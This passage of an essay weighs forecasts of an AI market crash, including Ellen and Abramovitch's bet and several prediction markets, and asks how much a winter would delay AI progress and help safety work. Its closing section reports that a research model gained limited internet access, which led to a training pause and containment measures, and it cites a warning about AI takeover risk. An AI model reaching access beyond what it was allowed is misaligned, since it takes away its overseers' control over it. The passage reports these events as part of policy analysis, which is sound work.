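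Ellen never said how large a "large reduction" had to be, so the prediction would be hard to judge now. Someone could cite the falls in AI funding and in Nvidia's shares during 2026 as evidence that Ellen was right, or Nvidia's growing revenue as evidence against it.

In April 2025, Remmelt Ellen looked for someone to bet against an AI crash in the next year, in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*. He would pay $3,125 if there was no crash and receive $25,000 if there was, which implies a crash probability of about 11%. His own guess for 2025 was 40%, though he said he would lower it once he had precise criteria. He noted that Metaculus forecasters were far more sceptical about an AI "bust or winter", but that their question had much stricter criteria than he would use for a crash.

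Ellen admitted he found a crash hard to define. It could mean a 40% fall in venture capital for AI startups, a 30% fall in chatbot subscriptions, or data-centre companies failing to cover their debts. In the discussion under *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, one commenter thought the recession risk made a general market crash alone more likely than the odds implied. Another suggested comparing AI with the rest of the economy, so that an ordinary recession would not count. Ellen preferred to measure the money flowing into AI companies and did not want to exclude recessions, because he cared whether the companies became weaker, not why.

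The forecaster and trader Marcus Abramovitch accepted the challenge. The terms appear in Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch (2025), *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Ellen would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026, and Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if there was. A crash meant that at least two of three revenue figures fell below a threshold:

| Revenue | Threshold for a crash | What happened |
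|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in 2025 or 2026 | Below $1.6 billion | $13.1 billion in 2025 |
| Anthropic, in 2025 or 2026 | Below $400 million | At least $1 billion in 2025 |
| Nvidia's data centres, in any quarter to the end of 2026 | Below $8.5 billion | About $108 billion in the latest quarter |

At these odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of a crash is 16.7%. Ellen put the chance at about 25%, so he expected to gain $2,500 (0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000). Abramovitch put it at about 4%, mostly to allow for fraud or internal turmoil at one of the companies, so he expected to gain $3,800. Eleven days after the announcement, Ellen lowered his estimate to 12.5%, which meant he expected to lose $1,250, but he kept the bet.

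Ellen had changed his mind because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. According to the original announcement, he already thought a crash was most plausible "on the investment side" and that subscription revenue might mostly hold up. A commenter asked how that fit with criteria that required revenue to fall by at least half. Ellen answered that the criteria were a compromise. He had first proposed measures of investment, but Abramovitch wanted to avoid anything that interest rates, tariffs or one enormous funding round could move.

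They had also considered Anthropic's valuation. Ellen worried that the company would avoid selling shares at a lower price unless it had to, much as homeowners hold on to their houses in a downturn. So he agreed to a bet that he could lose even if he was right about investors.

A commenter under *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* calculated that OpenAI had earned at least $3.3 billion in the first two months of 2026 and Anthropic about $1.5 billion. Both companies had therefore passed the bet's thresholds for 2025 and 2026, and Nvidia's figure alone could not meet the bet's definition of a crash, so the deadline no longer mattered. Abramovitch had reached the same conclusion a month earlier and had asked for payment.

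Nvidia's data-centre revenue was never close to its threshold of $8.5 billion either. It was $41.1 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to the forecasting website Good Judgment Open, and would have to drop by 92% from its latest level to fall below the threshold. Abramovitch won easily, but the bet did not test Ellen's forecast of an investment crash by August 2029, which is still unresolved.

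### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a rough probability. Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?*, which opened in November 2025, pays out if at least three of six events happen within 90 days:

- Nvidia's shares close 50% below their record.
- A fund that tracks chipmakers' shares closes 40% below its record.
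- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip stays at or below $1 an hour for five days.
- Any one of five hardware companies, including TSMC and Super Micro, closes 50% below its record.

Half of these events concern chip and hardware shares, which tend to fall together, so the market is mostly a bet on a severe fall in those shares. Super Micro's shares were already more than 50% below their 2024 peak when trading began, so on a literal reading the last condition was met from the first day and only two more events were needed. The H100 condition is also odd, because progress could satisfy it. The chip dates from 2022, and much better new chips could lower its rental price.

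Polymarket traders gave the event a 23% chance in mid-May 2026, 20.4% in mid-June, 12% in August and 6% on 10 October. Most of the decline occurred because less time remained for the event to happen, and traders became only slightly more optimistic about AI. If the risk per day had stayed at the level implied in May, the probability would still have fallen to about 20% by mid-June and 9% by 10 October.

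24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) argues that the figure should be taken seriously because people have real money at risk. But in mid-June, CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* showed only about $85,000 in open bets from 235 traders, so one wealthy person could have moved the price.

There is also some reason to think the May price was too high. Entropic Thoughts (2026), a newsletter whose writer finished just outside the top 5% in a large forecasting contest for 2025, gave a 12% chance in the 2026 contest that Nvidia's shares would fall to nearly half their value at some point in the year. Polymarket's event would almost certainly require a fall on that scale and at least one other event, although Polymarket measures the fall from Nvidia's record price and the contest measures it from the price at the start of the year.

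Manifold, where people trade with play money, has hosted many looser questions. In December 2025, with only weeks left in the year, its traders gave a 6% chance to an AI winter in 2025 and a 5% chance to an AI bubble popping that year. At about the same time, the market *AI bubble pops in 2026?* stood at 45%, and by March 2026 traders had lowered it to 25%.

That market requires a fall of at least 20%, sustained over three months, in the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies, or a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 index that major financial media blame on an AI bubble. The criteria don't say whether each company has to fall or only their combined value. On either reading, such a fall should be much more likely than the near-collapse that Polymarket's market requires, but the two markets had similar prices in the spring, so at least one price was probably wrong.

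Requiring a fall to last three months makes a large difference to what counts as a crash. *Magnificent Seven bubble pops* (Dumbledores_Army, 2024), a Metaculus question about the same companies, ran from March 2024 to the end of 2025. Nvidia's shares fell about 37% between January and April 2025, then reached a new record in June. That would have been a crash under a definition that counted any steep fall.

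Other markets depend on what news outlets or economists say. Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* requires three major news outlets to describe an "AI bubble burst" or equivalent, as well as a sustained fall in shares or venture funding. Traders gave this 39% in April 2026. Manifold's *Will there be an AI bubble before 2030?*, at 65% that month, only requires economists to agree that AI companies were significantly overvalued at some point in the decade, whether or not the bubble bursts.

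Intention may be the hardest criterion to apply. The creator of the Manifold market *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* ruled that a winter caused by an AI acting on its own would not count, but that one caused jointly by people and AI might. The creator also warned traders not to be confident about how borderline cases would turn out.

A Metaculus question listed beside Anthony's in November 2025 covered total annual investment in AI companies, in 2021 dollars. The 74 forecasters expected $634 billion for 2025 and $1.91 trillion for 2032. These forecasts don't rule out a crash in between, but they show that most of the forecasters expected investment to continue.

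### The record so far

| Forecast | What had to happen | Probability | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony, 2018 | AI winter index at the end of 2021 | None (forecast value −0.632) | −0.5 |
| Hanson's topic, 2019 | DeepMind loses 20% of its staff in a year | Under 15%, from one commenter | No |
| McCluskey, 2019 | AI clearly declines within about five years | 10%, with 50% for "ambiguous" | No, on most measures |
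| Grunewald, 2023 | Annual AI investment falls at least 50% by 2030 | 5% | Open |
| Ellen, 2024 | Large fall in AI investment and shares by August 2029 | 80% or more, later between 40% and 90% | Open |
| Ellen and Abramovitch, 2025 | Two of three revenue thresholds missed by the end of 2026 | Ellen 25%, then 12.5%; Abramovitch 4% | No |
| Manifold, December 2025 | An AI winter in 2025 | 6% | No |
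| Manifold, 2026 | Magnificent Seven fall 20%, or Nasdaq-100 falls 15% and media blame AI | 45%, then 25% | Open until 31 December |
| Polymarket, 2026 | Three of six events within 90 days | 23% in May, 6% in October | Open until 31 December |
| Manifold, to the end of 2027 | Press declares a burst, and shares or funding fall | 39% | Open |

The people who expected AI revenue to collapse were wrong. The two most interesting forecasts about investment, Grunewald's and Ellen's, still have years left, and one bad year could make both look very different.

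The years without a winter so far are only weak evidence for the optimists over the pessimists. If Grunewald's 5% is spread evenly over the period to 2030, the chance of getting from March 2023 to December 2026 without a winter is about 97%, compared with about 90% on the base rate of two winters in 70 years. That outcome would favour his estimate by a factor of only 1.08. At that rate, it would take about 110 years without a winter to favour his estimate by ten to one. A winter next year would favour the base rate by almost four to one.

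## Would a winter buy time for AI safety?

Some people who worry about advanced AI would welcome a winter. Erich Grunewald, who worked on AI governance and expected a winter to put him out of a job, still thought one would be vastly better than some of the alternatives. He believed humanity was completely unprepared for transformative AI (AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did).

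Others see a crash as a chance to act. Remmelt Ellen (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, argues that executives short of money would struggle to fight off restrictions, journalists would turn on companies they used to praise, and the public would be furious about the waste. He wants campaigners to prepare for this. If he had won his bet on a crash, he would have given the money to an organiser who could help communities "resist weakened AI companies", as he and Marcus explained when they announced the bet.

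In an earlier discussion that Ellen started, one commenter suggested using a lull in tech lobbying to pass controls on large models and agree on international treaties. Another thought many laid-off AI researchers could move into safety work. Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, also sees a crash as an opportunity for reform. According to Tech Policy Press' *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026), he warns lawmakers against waiting for the crisis and then writing inadequate policies in a hurry.

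### Cheap chips and overhang

Companies would keep their existing models and chips through a winter. In the comments on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that an AI developer can quickly cut its training and research budget, whereas a data centre needs years of use to pay for itself. A slump would therefore mostly hurt cloud companies. It would also make compute cheap, so AI developers might end up no worse off.

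Ellen admitted that he had forgotten this and found it worrying. He reasoned that the chips would last at least three years, and that researchers who no longer had to produce chatbots for investors could use them to invent new designs that need less compute and data. He concluded that a crash would not stop the companies without an organised movement. Another commenter expected that richer companies would buy the developers that failed, and that people would keep using AI as before.

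A crash in the United States might also help Chinese developers. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a future in which Chinese AI systems become the standard across much of the world, but adds that the US might respond with new export controls on advanced chips.

Ellen's worry is a version of the overhang argument, which comes mostly from the debate about deliberately pausing AI. An overhang is a stock of unused chips or ideas that builds up during a slowdown and allows fast progress afterward. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* explains the concern by imagining a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended, and capabilities might jump back to their old trend. The post concludes that there are no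 examples of overhang for other technologies.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple scenarios for what happens after a pause. In one, companies catch up with an underlying curve of progress, so the pause gains little time. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays AI by a year. Which is more plausible depends partly on how good a model the size of GPT-4 would have been if trained in 2018. If it would have been much weaker than GPT-4, extra chips alone are not enough for a jump in capability, because the methods for using them also have to improve.

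A winter should leave fewer unused chips than a pause of the same length. During a pause, customers would still pay for existing AI products, and chipmakers would still have money to develop better chips. In a winter, orders would fall and the next generation of chips would probably come later. Most of the spare chips would be ones companies had bought before the crash. An overhang of ideas could still build up, and Ellen fears that part most.

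### How much delay would flat spending buy?

The rough calculation below uses illustrative figures to estimate how much time a winter might buy. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the compute used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software (algorithms and training data).

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Each year, spending on training grows about 3.5-fold and chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar. Spending had not slowed by November 2026, when Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) put the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Gains from software are much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure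 is between twofold and 50-fold.

On these estimates, effective compute grows 5 × 10 = 50-fold a year. Now suppose that spending on the largest training runs stays flat for three years and then grows at its old rate again. Better chips and software would still multiply effective compute by 1.49 × 10 = 14.9 each year, or about 3,300 over the three years. On the old trend, the same progress would take

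ln 3,300 / ln 50 ≈ 2.1 years,

so the freeze buys about 0.9 years. If software improves only twofold a year, it buys 1.6 years, and if software improves 50-fold, it buys 0.7.

This assumes that software progress continues at full speed without more compute, which may be wrong. The Epoch post on software describes experiments in which switching from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 6.3-fold in very small training runs and 26-fold in runs 30 times as large. If many improvements work like this, companies that stop scaling up will also stop collecting some of the software gains. The delay then gets longer:

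| Yearly software gain during the freeze | Growth in effective compute over three years | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold, as before | 3,300-fold | 0.9 years |
| 3.2-fold | 105-fold | 1.8 years |
| 1.8-fold | 18-fold | 2.3 years |

The last row applies a result from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which models METR's time horizons, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. In the model, time horizons depend on effective compute, and software improves only as fast as companies can run experiments, which also takes compute. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, so the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizons. With flat spending, compute growth would slow from fivefold to 1.49-fold a year, which cuts the exponential rate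 to about a quarter (ln 1.49 / ln 5 ≈ 0.25). Three years of flat spending would therefore bring about nine months of normal progress.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the theory by comparing AI models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because training methods hardly differ within a family. Time horizons rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, as the theory predicts, but flattened somewhat at the high end. They don't consider this decisive.

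They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds 80% of the time is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them must come after the slowdown begins.

These delays are longer than those in the table because the slowdown never ends. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that if training compute grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, repeating the scaling of the six years or so after ChatGPT could take 20 to 25 years. A winter followed by a recovery would buy far less time.

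Even 2.3 years is probably too high an estimate of the delay from a three-year freeze. The table applies the slower rate of software progress from the first day, but in Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress slows gradually after compute stops growing. Their model also excludes the possibility that AI systems could improve software well enough for progress to accelerate without more chips. According to Epoch AI, estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for such acceleration. If it happened, a freeze might cause almost no delay.

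In a real winter, spending would fall, not just level off. But halving spending on the largest runs at the start and keeping it there for three years would add only 0.2 years to the shortest delay in the table and 0.4 to the longest. Training compute has been doubling about every five months, so a halving undoes only about five months of growth. Companies could also protect their largest runs by cutting elsewhere, because training accounts for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, according to the estimate Whitfill and colleagues use.

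### Would safety work survive?

The delay is useful only if people are still working on safety. *What happens if we have another AI winter* questions whether they could make good use of it, and quotes Benjamin Todd's warning that the wealth of many donors to AI safety rises and falls with AI shares. Safety teams inside AI companies depend on the same investors as everyone else there. The organisations that might hire laid-off AI researchers would be short of money too.

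The delay calculation gives a rough idea of how far safety funding could fall before a winter reduced the total amount of safety work. Suppose that funding falls during a three-year freeze and recovers afterwards, and that dangerous AI arrives only after the freeze. A delay of 0.9 years then increases total safety work only if funding falls by less than about 31% (0.93 / 3). With a delay of 2.3 years, funding could fall by up to 75%. This treats all safety work as equally valuable, but some of it may be possible only on the most capable models, shortly before the danger arrives.

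Some donors hold AI shares so that they will have the most money when AI is advancing fastest and the need is greatest. This works well if share prices fall when AI progress slows, but badly if they crash because of debt or price competition while the models keep improving.

### Would people still believe the warnings?

Todd also warned that a crash could make people who had raised the alarm look foolish and make new policies harder to pass. *Bubble Politics*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, explains in more detail how this could happen. Leicht expects AI progress to survive a crash because developers have already secured most of the money for the next few years of data centres. But experts on advanced AI won politicians' trust by correctly predicting that progress would be faster than most people thought. If politicians decide that a bubble has burst, that record will look like hype.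 The most ambitious safety policies would suffer especially, because the case for them usually depends on rapid progress.

Leicht advises people who have made bold public forecasts to keep quiet for a while after a crash. Even an accurate explanation of why the technology is still advancing would remind politicians of the earlier promises. This conflicts with Ellen's plan, which treats the months after a crash as the best time to campaign.

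Ellen answers that the campaign does not need to rely on forecasts of AGI. He lists groups that are already angry about AI, including artists, privacy advocates, families targeted by deepfakes, environmentalists and some Christians. One of his readers thought only investors would be outraged, and they were used to losing money. Ellen is probably right that complaints about present harms would survive a crash better than warnings about AGI. But the laws these groups want, such as those on privacy and copyright, might do little about the most dangerous models. Leicht worries that a crash would strengthen a populist movement against AI that ignores serious arguments about AI's effects.

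Yarrow Bouchard has the opposite concern, that people who expect AGI soon would learn too little from a crash. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (Bouchard, 2025) addresses effective altruists, members of a charitable movement that puts much of its effort into AI safety. Bouchard expects a crash to leave the movement's funding intact but fears that its members could avoid the lesson in two ways. They might reinterpret the forecast until it looks correct, for example by saying that AI would have reached the predicted level if safety measures had not held it back. They might also keep postponing the date, as Elon Musk has done with self-driving Teslas. Bouchard accepts that people can move a forecast for good reasons, but thinks repeated postponements should make them reconsider the whole argument.

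How much someone should learn from a crash depends on its cause. Take a person who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within five years and thinks a crash is twice as likely if it is not coming that soon. By Bayes' rule, a crash should lower the estimate to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 2) ≈ 18%.

A crash could be stronger evidence for longer AGI timelines if AI companies fail because their products are not useful than if they fail because competition has driven prices down. In the second case, a crash may be about as likely whether AGI is near or far, so timeline estimates should hardly change. People can choose whichever explanation suits them after a crash, which is a good reason to answer the question posed in *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* beforehand.

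Bouchard's case also needs updating because it relied partly on the claim that generative AI could offer businesses little practical or financial value. That claim is hard to maintain after the revenue growth of 2026.

In the comments on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one reader agreed that effective altruists overestimate how soon AGI will come, but argued that even a 10% chance would justify their work. The reader wanted them to emphasise their uncertainty, as they had before ChatGPT. A crash would weaken that argument much less than it would weaken a confident forecast of AGI by 2030. Another reader objected that money spent on AI safety could have gone to reducing other dangers, such as nuclear war, so a small chance of AGI is not enough to justify the spending.

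### How a deliberate pause differs

A company or government that deliberately pauses AI can choose what to stop. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

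OpenAI had already paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks that summer. The main reasons, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, were a security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many jobs stayed on hold until the company could move them to secured systems, and that safety and alignment work had priority. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that under the new rules, staff must pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

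A company short of money in an AI winter would probably protect the products that bring in revenue, even risky ones, and its safety staff would have to compete for a smaller budget. During a deliberate pause, by contrast, a company can keep paying its safety staff and give them the compute that the paused work would have used.

However, OpenAI's September pause was so short that, on Epoch's trend, the compute used in frontier training would grow by only about 5% in that time. Its rivals could also keep training. A company that paused for longer might lose its lead, unless it could catch up quickly afterwards, in which case the pause would have delayed AI very little. A winter could slow many companies at once without any agreement between them, but nobody can schedule one for when it would do the most good.

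The value of a delay depends on when the danger comes. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*. If the danger is three years away on the current trend, a three-year freeze starting now would delay it by 0.9 to 2.3 years, based on the figures in the table. If it is one year away and software progress doesn't slow, the same freeze would delay it by about five months. A winter that began in 2030 would be too late in both cases. At the historical rate of winters, the chance of one beginning within the next three years is about 8%.
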